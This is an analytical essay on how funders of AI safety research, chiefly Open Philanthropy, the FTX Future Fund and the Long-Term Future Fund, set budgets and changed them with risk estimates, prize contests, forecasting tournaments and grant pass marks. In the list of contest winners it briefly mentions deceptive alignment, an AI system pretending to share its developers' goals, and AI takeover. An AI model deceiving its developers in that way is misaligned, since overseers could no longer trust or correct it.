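Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that Open Philanthropy still had to build up its staff, but also wanted to sharpen its thinking about which causes deserved the money before it raised its annual giving much. Its giving had grown from about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, according to 80,000 Hours, and was then deliberately held at about that level for several years. Part of the limit on total spending was therefore a decision to wait until the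 organisation was clearer about its priorities. This was not simply a shortage of people, though more researchers on staff might have settled the questions sooner.

The donors could also have given money away with less staff time per dollar. For up to a tenth of their grants, programme officers already had only to send a very short email, and the grant went ahead after 24 hours unless a senior colleague saw a serious problem. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky said he was interested in going further by giving money to trusted individuals to grant as they saw fit. He thought their first million dollars might do more good than Open Philanthropy's last million, because they would have more time to spend on each grant. Tuna and Moskovitz were less excited by the idea, and there were practical obstacles. So the shortage of grantmakers depended partly on how closely the donors wanted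 their own organisation to check each grant.

### A separate pool for the long-term future

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published a plan to divide its capital between worldviews. It defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, about morality or what counts as good evidence, that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview puts most weight on the long-term future of civilisation. Another favours people who are alive now or soon will be, and a third also gives weight to animals.

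Karnofsky explained the difficulty to Wiblin and Harris with an example. Suppose $1,000 can help either one person or 1,000 chickens by the same amount. If a chicken matters a tenth as much as a person, helping the chickens does 100 times as much good, but if chickens don't matter at all, the money should go to the person. A funder that uses one measure for everything will let a nearly unanswerable question decide where all its money goes, and Open Philanthropy did not want to do that. It therefore planned to give each worldview its own pool of money and to judge a grant against the last dollar that the same pool would otherwise spend. It expected at least half of its capital to go to the long-term future, including AI safety, and about a tenth to well-evidenced charity for the poor.

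This greatly reduced the role of p, the probability of an AI catastrophe. Grants for AI research no longer had to compete with grants for malaria nets, and in a dedicated pool p mostly cancels out of the choice between spending now and spending later. But p could still affect spending, because the pool also had to pay for work on pandemics and on peace between the major powers. A higher p for AI would move money from those causes to AI.

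The size of the pool could also change. Open Philanthropy imagined the worldviews as separate people who might strike a bargain. The long-term pool would receive more money if the risk of a permanent collapse of civilisation within a century exceeded some level, and the other pools would receive more if the risk fell below some lower level. The plan left both levels blank. Under such a bargain, a revised risk estimate would change the division of money only if it crossed one of the two levels. The donors would make the final decision, and Open Philanthropy expected to phase in large changes over several years so that its programmes could plan.

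The exact size of the pool hardly mattered for AI safety in these years. Half of Moskovitz's fortune in 2021 was about $10 billion. Cook and Corlouer counted at most $244 million in Open Philanthropy's grants to AI safety since 2015. If a lower risk estimate had halved the pool, the remaining $5 billion would still have been about twenty times that amount.

Other causes were affected sooner. Karnofsky reported that in 2018 Open Philanthropy had leaned towards holding money in reserve instead of expanding its other programmes. It expected to recommend large sums for long-term causes eventually, although they had fewer projects ready to fund. If its leaders had thought those causes less important, some of this money might have gone to farm animal welfare or criminal justice reform, where staff already saw good grants beyond their budgets. Karnofsky also announced a team to examine the debatable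 beliefs behind how Open Philanthropy divided its money. His first example was the belief that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036.

### Todd's estimate of the excess

In a July 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd estimated that $46 billion had been committed and that $420 million was being given each year. He estimated that committed money had grown 4.6-fold since 2015, which he calculated as 37% a year, and that giving had grown by about 21% a year. The number of committed people had grown by 10–20% a year from 2018 to 2020, though he saw a reasonable chance that it had not grown at all in 2020.

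He illustrated the result by supposing that donors want to employ 30% of the people committed to effective altruism, at $100,000 each, and can spend 2% of their capital every year without ever running it down. In 2015 there were 2,500 such people, so employing 750 of them would have cost $75 million a year. Capital of $10 billion would have yielded $200 million, leaving $125 million a year with nobody to spend it on. In 2021, with $50 billion and 7,500 people, the excess would have been $775 million.

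The last row of the table excludes the founders of FTX, which collapsed the following year. Todd put Moskovitz's fortune at 2.6 times its 2015 value of $8 billion, or about $21 billion, and the combined total for Moskovitz and the FTX founders at $39 billion. That leaves about $18 billion for the FTX founders.

| | Capital | People | Yearly income at 2% | Wage bill | Excess | Income ÷ wage bill |
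|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $10 billion | 2,500 | $200 million | $75 million | $125 million | 2.7 |
| 2021 | $50 billion | 7,500 | $1,000 million | $225 million | $775 million | 4.4 |
| 2021 without FTX | $32 billion | 7,500 | $640 million | $225 million | $415 million | 2.8 |

Without FTX, there was about as much money per person in 2021 as in 2015. The excess still more than tripled, but mainly because money and the number of people both grew. If both had tripled, the excess would have tripled too, to $375 million. So the claim that money grew faster than the number of people to fund after 2015 rested mostly on the paper value of FTX, a young company whose founders had so far given only millions of dollars a year. Todd warned that its value could easily fall by 80%.

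Other inputs matter as much. If each employee costs $300,000 once managers, offices and computing are included, the 2015 excess becomes a shortage of $25 million and the 2021 excess falls to $325 million. The 2% assumption, however, understates the excess, because Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give their money away within their lifetimes and so had to spend faster than a fund meant to last forever. Todd called the numbers "semi-made-up", which is fair. They show how an excess can arise, but are too rough to establish how large it was.

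They also cover the whole of effective altruism, including global health, where Todd was less sure there was any excess. And donors can pay people outside the movement, such as academics, as Open Philanthropy did in Berkeley and Montreal. Todd acknowledged this, and said the real loss was some especially good opportunities that needed people who shared the movement's outlook.

His opinion had also changed quickly. In the 2020 conversation that Koehler and colleagues published, he guessed that the number of people was growing by 30% a year and thought the excess had shrunk. Eight months later, after a boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies and a survey that estimated the growth in people at 14%, he thought the excess was larger than ever. The supply of researchers could not have changed that much in that time.

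When Todd gave up the phrase "funding overhang" in 2022, he also guessed how far the funding bar had moved for causes concerned with the long-term future. He thought it had fallen from 10 to 2 , in arbitrary units, since 2015, then risen to 3 after markets fell. Under the spending rule, a bar one-fifth as high justifies the same extra grants as a fivefold rise in the risk estimate p. If Todd was roughly right, the growth of donors' fortunes had justified as many extra grants as that rise in p would have, with no change in anyone's view of the danger. He thought a twofold change in the bar would seldom alter a decision, but a fivefold or tenfold change was much more likely to.

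### Talent, training and vetting

Todd told Koehler and colleagues that anyone above a certain level of skill in technical AI safety could usually get a job, since companies, universities and nonprofits all had money to hire. Higher pay would help only a little to attract more people. Researchers choose better problems if they care about the outcome, and the people who care most tend to be the least interested in money. Universities also often have fixed salary scales. A nonprofit that pays a new recruit three times as much as everyone else will soon have to raise everyone's pay, so one extra researcher may cost far more than one salary.

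*How to turn money into AI safety?*, a 2021 essay that started a long online discussion, argued that talented people were available but that the field was short of training, research groups and vetting. A new researcher needs an experienced supervisor. A new group needs founders whom funders trust, and founders earn that trust by working in an existing group. The number of groups can therefore grow only as fast as people learn the work, gain a reputation and leave to start their own. Better vetting would speed this up, because a grantmaker who could talk to an applicant every day for a week, instead of for an hour, could safely back someone with no reputation.

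The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Todd was counting fully trained researchers and the essay was counting people who might become researchers. The practical question is whether money can turn potential researchers into trained ones.

One reply to *How to turn money into AI safety?* said that money could buy safety only on a small scale, because nobody understood the problem well enough. Nobody knew what to put in a textbook, and existing groups could not absorb many recruits without knowing how to break the problem into parts. If funding grew sharply, people would mostly learn to please grantmakers. Another participant answered that this also happens when money is scarce, since rejected applicants learn to imitate the projects that funders like. Someone else wanted funders to screen out only fraud and work that was not really about safety, then fund almost everything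 else, because people would forget the mediocre results. The objection was that the field had no reliable way to tell which results were mediocre.

If the first reply is right, returns on extra money fell very steeply in 2021, and a higher risk estimate would have justified little extra spending on research. If most of the weaker projects were merely unproven, a funder who became more worried had good reason to fund many more of them. Neither side had much evidence, because the field had never funded research on a much larger scale with light vetting.

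Some of the participants simply needed money. One, from a university safety laboratory, wrote that academic groups like theirs had no large computing clusters and that theirs had no research engineers. Some of its safety projects had been waiting for more than a year. Another knew two talented people, one of them among the best machine learning students in France, who had tried to enter the field and found too few jobs and internships. An independent researcher wrote that everyone asked for courses and textbooks but that grants and jobs went to people with research results, so he avoided the teaching projects he thought most valuable. A funder can pay for computers, engineers' salaries and several years of someone's work on a course. These needs went unfunded while billions of dollars remained invested, which suggests that Open Philanthropy either had not had time to look at such requests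 or did not think them good enough.

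## The prizes of 2022 and 2023 for changing a funder's mind about AI risk

In 2022 and 2023, two large funders of AI safety offered prizes for arguments that would change their estimates of AI risk. This is the main evidence against part (b) of the funders' claim, because a funder would have little reason to pay for a better estimate if it thought the estimate would hardly change its giving.

The Future Fund, which gave away money from FTX to improve humanity's long-term prospects, made the earlier offer. On 23 September 2022, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on the fund's basic assumptions about AI. They thought outsiders had not examined those assumptions closely enough. They wrote that it was quite possible that the whole subject was "a misguided sideshow", that the fund should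 concentrate on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected at least one of these was true. If so, they wanted to know quickly, because it would change how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

| Question | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
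| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The estimates were Nick Beckstead's own, and he noted that they did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team or the donors. One reader asked whether Beckstead controlled all of the fund's money, because if he didn't, it would make sense to try to persuade the other managers and trustees too.

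### What the thresholds imply

To win $500,000, an entrant had to persuade the fund to halve an estimate or slightly more than double it. The $1.5 million prizes required a change by a factor of roughly four to seven. A convincing argument that the risk was 12% rather than 15% would not have won either prize. So the fund did not treat small refinements as decisive, which fits part (b).

The fund set its thresholds partly for practical reasons. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that large changes would have clearer consequences for their work and be easier to recognise, and that fewer people aim for them. The thresholds therefore don't show that the fund would have kept the same budget at 10% or 25%.

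In a comment on the announcement, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a mathematical reason for ignoring small changes in a funder's estimates. Suppose a funder thinks early and late AGI are equally likely, expects logarithmic returns, and splits its money evenly between preparing for each. If it learns that early AGI has a 51% chance, it moves 1% of its money, and each dollar moved does only slightly more good than before. A change ten times as large moves ten times as much money, and the gain per dollar moved is also about ten times as large, so the change is worth about a hundred times as much. A funder can therefore have good reason to look for large errors in its estimates but almost no reason to pay for small corrections.

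A larger increase in the estimated risk can justify a smaller increase in spending. If safety work cuts the odds of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, then compared with its value at a 15% risk, a given programme is worth about 1.8 times as much at 35% and about 1.5 times as much at 75%. An argument that won the $1.5 million prize by moving the estimate to just above 75% could therefore have justified less extra spending than one that won $500,000.

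The smaller prizes rewarded entries that improved the fund's understanding as well as those that changed its estimates. The fund offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the questions and $200,000 for the standard critique of its position, even if its estimates did not change. It also promised $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 each to at least three more, so it expected to pay at least $195,000 even if nobody changed its mind. A reader suggested rewarding arguments that made the fund more confident in its existing estimates, since a more confident funder might spend faster. Beckstead called this reasonable but thought that it would complicate the contest and that the best way to test a view was to see the strongest arguments for a different one.

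The size of the prizes is weaker evidence of the fund's expectations than it seems, because the fund had to pay them only if it changed its mind. And $500,000 is only 0.5% of $100 million, so the prize was worth paying if a corrected estimate made that $100 million do even 1% more good. Beckstead and colleagues also wanted to find out whether prizes were a good way to give away money on a large scale. Knowing this would help any funder with more money than staff, whether or not its risk estimates changed.

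### What the contest left out

Michael Dickens, another commenter, pointed out that the contest covered only part of what determines the value of a grant. Moving the 15% estimate to 1.5% would be very hard. Changing someone's estimate of the cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten would probably be much easier and would change the value of a grant just as much, but the contest offered no prize for it. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

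Dickens also doubted that money was the right measure of cost. Solving alignment might take $1 billion, which the fund could afford, but also 20 person-years of senior grantmakers' time to allocate the money well. A tenfold change in the value of grants would then matter less than tenfold. A higher risk estimate could still raise spending when grantmakers are scarce, because grantmakers who think each grant does more good can justify spending less time checking it.

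In November 2022, with about six weeks left in the contest, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff resigned, which left many applicants across the field without money they had counted on. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably never be paid. Nobody learned whether an entry would have moved an estimate past a threshold, or whether hundreds of millions of dollars would have followed.

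### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy soon announced a contest with the same purpose and a smaller prize pool. It said that people had already put a lot of time into entries for the Future Fund, and that it did not want their effort to be wasted. Because the contest was partly meant to make use of that work, it is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy itself felt it needed better estimates. But Open Philanthropy had been interested in such questions since at least 2017, when it published an essay on technical and philosophical questions that might affect its grantmaking.

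The contest ran from March to May 2023 and posed the two questions described earlier, on AGI's arrival and its danger. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* offered six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000. Open Philanthropy's staff and contractors judged the essays, giving 67% of the marks for considerations that changed a judge's beliefs about either question and 33% for clarifying the underlying concepts. The rules set no threshold for how much beliefs had to change, so Open Philanthropy would pay all six prizes even if the best essay hardly changed any judge's beliefs.

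It received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the winners:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow ($50,000) argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.
- Quintin Pope ($50,000) argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities that its alignment does not survive.
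- David Wheaton ($37,500) put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1%.
- Zach Freitas-Groff ($37,500) estimated the risk of an AI takeover from classes of comparable events.
- Michael Cohen ($25,000) argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from an existential point of view.
- Alex Bates ($25,000) examined how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk.

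Schukraft warned that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, and that the judges had sometimes liked an essay for its clear argument even though they rejected its conclusion.

A reader asked how far the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that the organisation had no single view, and that he would not interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even among the judges. He was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical about AI risk than Open Philanthropy, because the contest had looked for the best challenges to its position. Other readers asked whether any judge had changed an estimate, and how. Schukraft's announcement and reply gave no figures and mentioned no change to any grant.

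### The superforecasters' lower estimates

Open Philanthropy separately awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

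This disagreement was large enough to affect a budget. If a funder with a fixed funding bar moved all the way from 3% to 0.38%, its best AI safety budget would fall to about an eighth of its size with logarithmic returns. If returns diminish faster, as Open Philanthropy's old American grants suggest, the budget would fall by about half. But the tournament's participants agreed much more about priorities than about probabilities, and both groups treated AI as a priority for additional resources. That is some support for part (b), though a cause can keep its rank while its best budget shrinks.

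Open Philanthropy also funded a more direct test with a $231,000 contract, in which superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The Future Fund had started the project, and Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX collapsed. Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than he had been about the early premises. They gave a 58% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, compared with his 40%. But they gave only a 5% chance that the resulting damage would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power, where he had given 40%. Overall, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 1%, compared with his original 5%.

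Even these estimates were imprecise. When Carlsmith multiplied the superforecasters' median answers for the six premises, he got about 0.2%, a fifth of the figure they had given directly. Asked separately, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, if AGI arrived by 2070. That question is close to the Future Fund's main one, and 6% is below the 7% for which the fund had offered $500,000.

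Carlsmith, however, moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their forecasts on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He was one researcher and did not set the budget, but his reaction shows that a large, well-funded challenge can leave an estimate nearly unchanged.

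There were reasons for his caution. A tournament participant, commenting on Carlsmith's account, wrote that their own subgroup had barely argued and that most superforecasters had not engaged deeply with the arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Underestimating AI progress is stronger evidence that the superforecasters misjudged timing than that they misjudged how dangerous AI would be once built.

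### How far Open Philanthropy's own staff disagreed

Two years before the contest, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk. He reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) that 44 of about 117 people replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Four Open Philanthropy staff answered 6%, 35%, 50% and 50%.

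Four people are not a representative sample, and some answered quickly. One of those who said 50% had not thought much about the numbers, and the person who said 35% had not worked on AI for about four years.

Bensinger also asked how likely the same loss was to result from humanity doing too little technical safety research. This is closer to what a funder of such research needs to know, because it leaves out danger that research could not remove. The person who had answered 6% to the first question now said 5%, and the one who had answered 35% said 25%. The two who had answered 50% said 15% and 20%. So the two people most worried about AI saw less for research to achieve than a less worried colleague did. The question was about a far bigger research effort than any donor could pay for, so the answers are at best a rough guide to the value of the next grant.

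Another respondent, who gave wide ranges instead of single figures, was starting to think that such probabilities were essential for some decisions about which cause to work on, but unhelpful to people trying to solve the problem. Once a programme exists, most of a grantmaker's decisions are about which researchers and projects to support.

The judges of the 2023 contest disagreed about as widely. On both questions, their estimates spanned at least the gap between the Future Fund's two $500,000 thresholds. The exact figure therefore probably did not decide whether Open Philanthropy funded AI safety, though its leaders may have used an average, or their own estimates, to decide how much to spend.

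### Beliefs that mattered, or a check on a decision already made

The prizes could mean that these funders' budgets depended heavily on their beliefs about AI risk, or that they had already decided and wanted to check whether they had missed something. The evidence favours a different reading for each funder.

The Future Fund had good reason to say that its beliefs about AI risk mattered. It said it had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and hoped to improve decisions involving hundreds of millions. It could also have spent that money on other threats to humanity's future, so a different risk estimate could have changed its AI budget.

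For Open Philanthropy, which had funded AI safety for eight years when it judged its contest, the second reading fits better. The six prizes, the award for the tournament and the review of Carlsmith's report together cost $531,000, or about 0.2% of the $244 million in AI safety grants that Cook and Corlouer had counted by 2022. But Schukraft mentioned that Open Philanthropy had recommended a further $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute's research, which suggests it thought forecasts could make a difference.

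Open Philanthropy's earlier requests for criticism had also changed little. In a comment on the Future Fund's announcement, a user called nostalgebraist recalled that Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews of its reports on AI timelines and economic growth. Some reviewers disagreed strongly, including the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who put the chance of explosive growth at close to zero. Karnofsky nonetheless came away more convinced of his broader view that this could be the most important century in history. Nostalgebraist asked why the reviews had not changed the funders' views, since experts would be unlikely to enter a contest if they thought past criticism had achieved nothing. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, answered that the reviews were more favourable than the quoted passages suggested and that he had published a response to each. The contests provide no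 way to tell whether the funders' views survived review because they were sound or because the funders were stubborn.

They also leave part (b) largely untested. A contest can show whether an argument changes a funder's estimate, but part (b) is about what happens to spending afterward. The Future Fund closed before it could judge any entries, and Open Philanthropy reported no large change in its estimate.

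If either funder had greatly revised its estimate of the risk, the effect on spending would have depended on the direction of the revision. A shortage of researchers or grantmakers limits how fast spending can rise, but a funder can cut spending without finding anyone new. If the superforecasters had persuaded Open Philanthropy's leaders that the risk was a fifth of what they had thought, the leaders could have declined to renew grants as they ended. The winning essays and the tournament results mostly supported lower estimates of the risk, but Open Philanthropy did not cut its spending on AI safety, which rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

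## The Long-Term Future Fund in 2023: good applications and too little money

Sixteen months after Todd estimated that donors had far more money than people to spend it on, the FTX fortune, one of the two largest in his estimate, collapsed. FTX's Future Fund had opened to the public in February 2022, and by mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which about $20 million went to AI. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund gave more than 100 people outside its staff their own budgets for making grants.

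A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a July 2023 post about the shortage that followed, thought the Future Fund's money had made the field grow because its low bar let more projects start and encouraged more people to join. In the commenter's view, some of the projects probably didn't deserve a grant, but others were good and had founders who lacked connections or wrote poor proposals.

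After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the departing staff of its Future Fund wrote in a letter that the fund seemed unable to honour many grants it had committed to (Fortune, 2022). According to one commenter, some organisations that had received FTX money were afraid to spend it in case they had to return it in the bankruptcy. Many of the people FTX's money had attracted to the field stayed and applied to the remaining funders.

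### Open Philanthropy's higher bar

Karnofsky (2022) announced on 10 November, in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its bar for grants aimed at the long-term future, including AI safety grants. If FTX stopped giving, Open Philanthropy would have many more projects to choose between and would have to reject a larger share of them. Its capital had also fallen over the past year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, while the field and Open Philanthropy's own spending were growing. Open Philanthropy paused most new long-term commitments while staff worked out how high the bar should be.

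A reader, Jakob, replied that Open Philanthropy should instead spend much more for about a year. It had long said it was held back by a lack of good projects that were ready to start, and now there were projects that were staffed, vetted and already under way. Another reader, James Ozden, objected that FTX had vetted them against a lower bar, when more money was available. Both can be right, since the bar depends on how much money there is.

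Karnofsky explained the new bar in January 2023, in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff ranked nearly all the long-term grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They then divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They decided to fund tier 4 and above, plus tier 5 grants that met certain conditions, such as not taking too long to investigate.

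About 40% of Open Philanthropy's grants from those 18 months, by value, would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would have qualified. He did not think the other 45% had been bad grants. He also expected total long-term spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

Risk estimates had little influence on this decision. Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, a funder should set its bar by estimating how much good each grant does per dollar, perhaps measured by how much it reduces the probability of existential catastrophe. He had tried this and seen others try, but the results had never persuaded him to depart from his more informal judgements. Doing it well would take a lot of time, and he preferred to spend that time finding and checking grants.

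Open Philanthropy therefore started from a sustainable rate of spending. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends 8% of its initial capital each year will run out in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% will run out in about 50. Karnofsky wrote that under the new bar, Open Philanthropy could roughly double its spending before it was on course to run out in about 20 years. That implies a starting rate of about 4% a year, at which the money would never run out.

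Doubling every estimate of catastrophic risk would have left this calculation unchanged, as it would for any dedicated pool of money. Higher estimates might have enlarged the pool, because Open Philanthropy's staff were reviewing their conservative assumption that long-term causes would get 30–50% of its money. Shorter timelines would probably have mattered more, because Open Philanthropy was short of money only because it planned to spread its capital over decades.

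### Reports that grantmakers had run out of money

In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that money had become the limit on alignment grantmaking within the past month or two. For years before that, grantmakers had told him that they lacked people and projects to fund. He had heard that Lightspeed Grants, a new funder backed by Tallinn, had received far more promising applications than it could pay for, and that the Long-Term Future Fund could not afford all the grants it wanted to make. He was not a grantmaker and said his evidence was mostly word of mouth.

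In one reply, a rejected applicant to Lightspeed reported that about 600 applicants had asked for roughly $150 million from a round with $5 million to give. Those totals don't show how many applicants deserved a grant. Another commenter's rough model put the high-quality requests at only $2 million to $3 million, with a range from $25,000 to $25 million. The round may therefore have had enough money for every good applicant, or as little as a fifth of what they needed.

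Other replies blamed a shortage of grantmakers. One commenter said Open Philanthropy staff had told them at a conference that they had too few qualified people to hand out AI safety money fast enough. Another noted that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging about $38,000. If a small grant takes about as long to check as a large one, a funder short of grantmakers will favour large organisations, and many individuals will get nothing however much money it has. Someone else answered that Open Philanthropy had just raised its bar for grants and given a shortage of money as one reason, which is what a funder limited by money would do.

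Each explanation probably fits a different funder. Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars but too little staff time to check hundreds of small requests. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers, nearly all of them part-time, specialised in small requests but could not pay for all the ones they liked. Open Philanthropy could have eased both problems by giving the fund more money to distribute.

Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, but in 2023 it stopped promising fixed amounts. That August, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who worked on the fund, appealed to donors in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023). ("LTFF" is the Long-Term Future Fund, and "EAIF" is a related fund for community projects.) They wrote that Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. The fund wanted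 more independence, and Open Philanthropy wanted to be less entangled with it. A reader, Michael St. Jules, suspected another reason, that the fund's grants might no longer meet Open Philanthropy's higher bar.

### Applications and pass marks

The Long-Term Future Fund's records are better evidence than Wentworth's conversations. Zhang and Parikh published some of them earlier in August 2023 in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* From March 2022 to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263, for a total of about $9.1 million and an average of about $34,600 per grant. These totals include biosecurity and other work on the long-term future as well as AI safety.

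One fund manager assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score is above a pass mark, which was 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. By August it was 2.9, because the managers expected to run short of money.

Zhang described a common type of applicant near these thresholds as a student at a leading university, or a recent graduate, seeking money for independent research. The applicant has shown some interest in the field and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. A mentor may be excited about the proposal, but the fund's managers are not. Zhang thought the typical application of this kind would have just passed before November 2022, but would have fallen a little short when the threshold was 2.5 and had little chance at 2.9.

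The fund's monthly spending also fell. It paid out $12.16 million in the 16 months to the end of April 2023, or about $760,000 a month, and accepted 37.4% of applications (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Over the next 11 months, it paid out $5.36 million, or about $490,000 a month, and accepted 19.3% of applications (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*).

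The managers thought applications had become better and more numerous, which suggests that the acceptance rate did not fall because applications got worse. They were asking for donations at the time, which is a reason for some caution, but their accounts were fairly specific. Lawrence Chan, who had assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund could afford. Oliver Habryka wrote that part of the backlog came from SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Many of its participants had applied for money to continue the research they had begun there, and their applications were better than usual.

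The Long-Term Future Fund had itself given SERI MATS $316,000. Funders had paid for years to train researchers, and some of those researchers finished their training just as the money to employ them ran short.

### What each sum would have bought

Funders rarely publish what they would do with more or less money, but Zhang and Parikh did so for five possible budgets. Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications by average score and added up their costs from the top to find which applications each budget would cover. He and Zhang then picked some applications at random from each part of the list, and Zhang combined them into fictional examples. For each budget, the table gives one example of a grant it would add to those in the rows above.

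| Money for six months | Pass mark | One of the grants it would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 2.9 | $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced AI models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests for nine months |
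| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to change research topic, after an earlier training grant had produced no substantial results |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | $2,000 for a PhD student to present an alignment paper that the fund's managers did not think particularly important |

Project quality seems to decline gradually as the budget grows, with no obvious point at which good projects run out. The $5 million budget still adds work that many funders would be glad to support. But the last $2.5 million would have gone partly to projects the managers did not find very useful.

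The list does not show how steeply returns fall. The managers score applications mainly to decide whether to fund them, and they take less care over those clearly above or below the funding threshold. They do not estimate good per dollar, so a grant that scores 4 is not necessarily twice as good as one that scores 2. The fictional examples also leave out much of what the managers consider about each applicant.

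The two ends of the list are the least realistic. With only $100,000, many of the managers would probably have quit. With $10 million, they might have looked for better projects or saved some of the money. A funder that looks for projects itself may therefore see returns fall more slowly than the list suggests.

Before November 2022, when the pass mark was 2.0, the fund never spent $7.5 million in six months because too few applications reached the mark. An extra $1 million in early 2022 would have funded little more work of that standard, whereas a few more strong applicants would have raised spending at once. In 2023 enough applications reached the mark to use $7.5 million, but the fund had only about $1 million in reserves and firm pledges. By August 2023 the managers were already turning away people they would have funded a year earlier, so more money would have raised spending, while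 more applicants could only have replaced others who would have been funded.

### How beliefs could reach the budget

Suppose the fund's managers had decided in August 2023 that p was twice as high as they had thought. Every AI safety application would have seemed twice as valuable, but the managers would have had no more money for grants. They could not have drawn on later years' money, because the fund evens out its spending over months and does not usually save from one year to the next. At most, they could have moved some money from biosecurity to AI. Only donors could have changed the total, by giving more to the fund and less to something else.

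Zhang and Parikh wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months, with $1 million a month going to grants and $200,000 in total to running costs. They expected about $700,000 from individual donors, which Open Philanthropy's match would increase to $2.1 million. If individual donors had become worried enough about AI to give twice as much, the fund would have had $4.2 million. Each extra dollar would have brought in two more from Open Philanthropy, though it might otherwise have spent that money on similar work.

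Zhang and Parikh blamed the low donations on the FTX crash, on other organisations that now needed money from the same donors, and on a poor year for technology shares and cryptocurrencies. As far as they could tell, donors had not become less worried about AI. Concern about AI was, if anything, growing. One commenter on Wentworth's post had left Amazon that year, partly because of layoffs there and partly because the release of GPT-4 had made AI safety seem more urgent. So a higher p can also bring a funder more applicants. Wentworth thought researchers might be turning to AI safety faster than donors, in which case growing concern would at first have made the shortage of money worse.

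Doubts about whether the work helped also cost the fund money. A LessWrong user called sapphire wrote that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not suspected that AI safety funding was helping companies build more powerful AI. The donation would have been about half of what the fund expected from individuals over six months, and worth $900,000 to $1.2 million with the match. A more exact estimate of p would not have resolved this objection, because sapphire doubted that r′(x) was positive.

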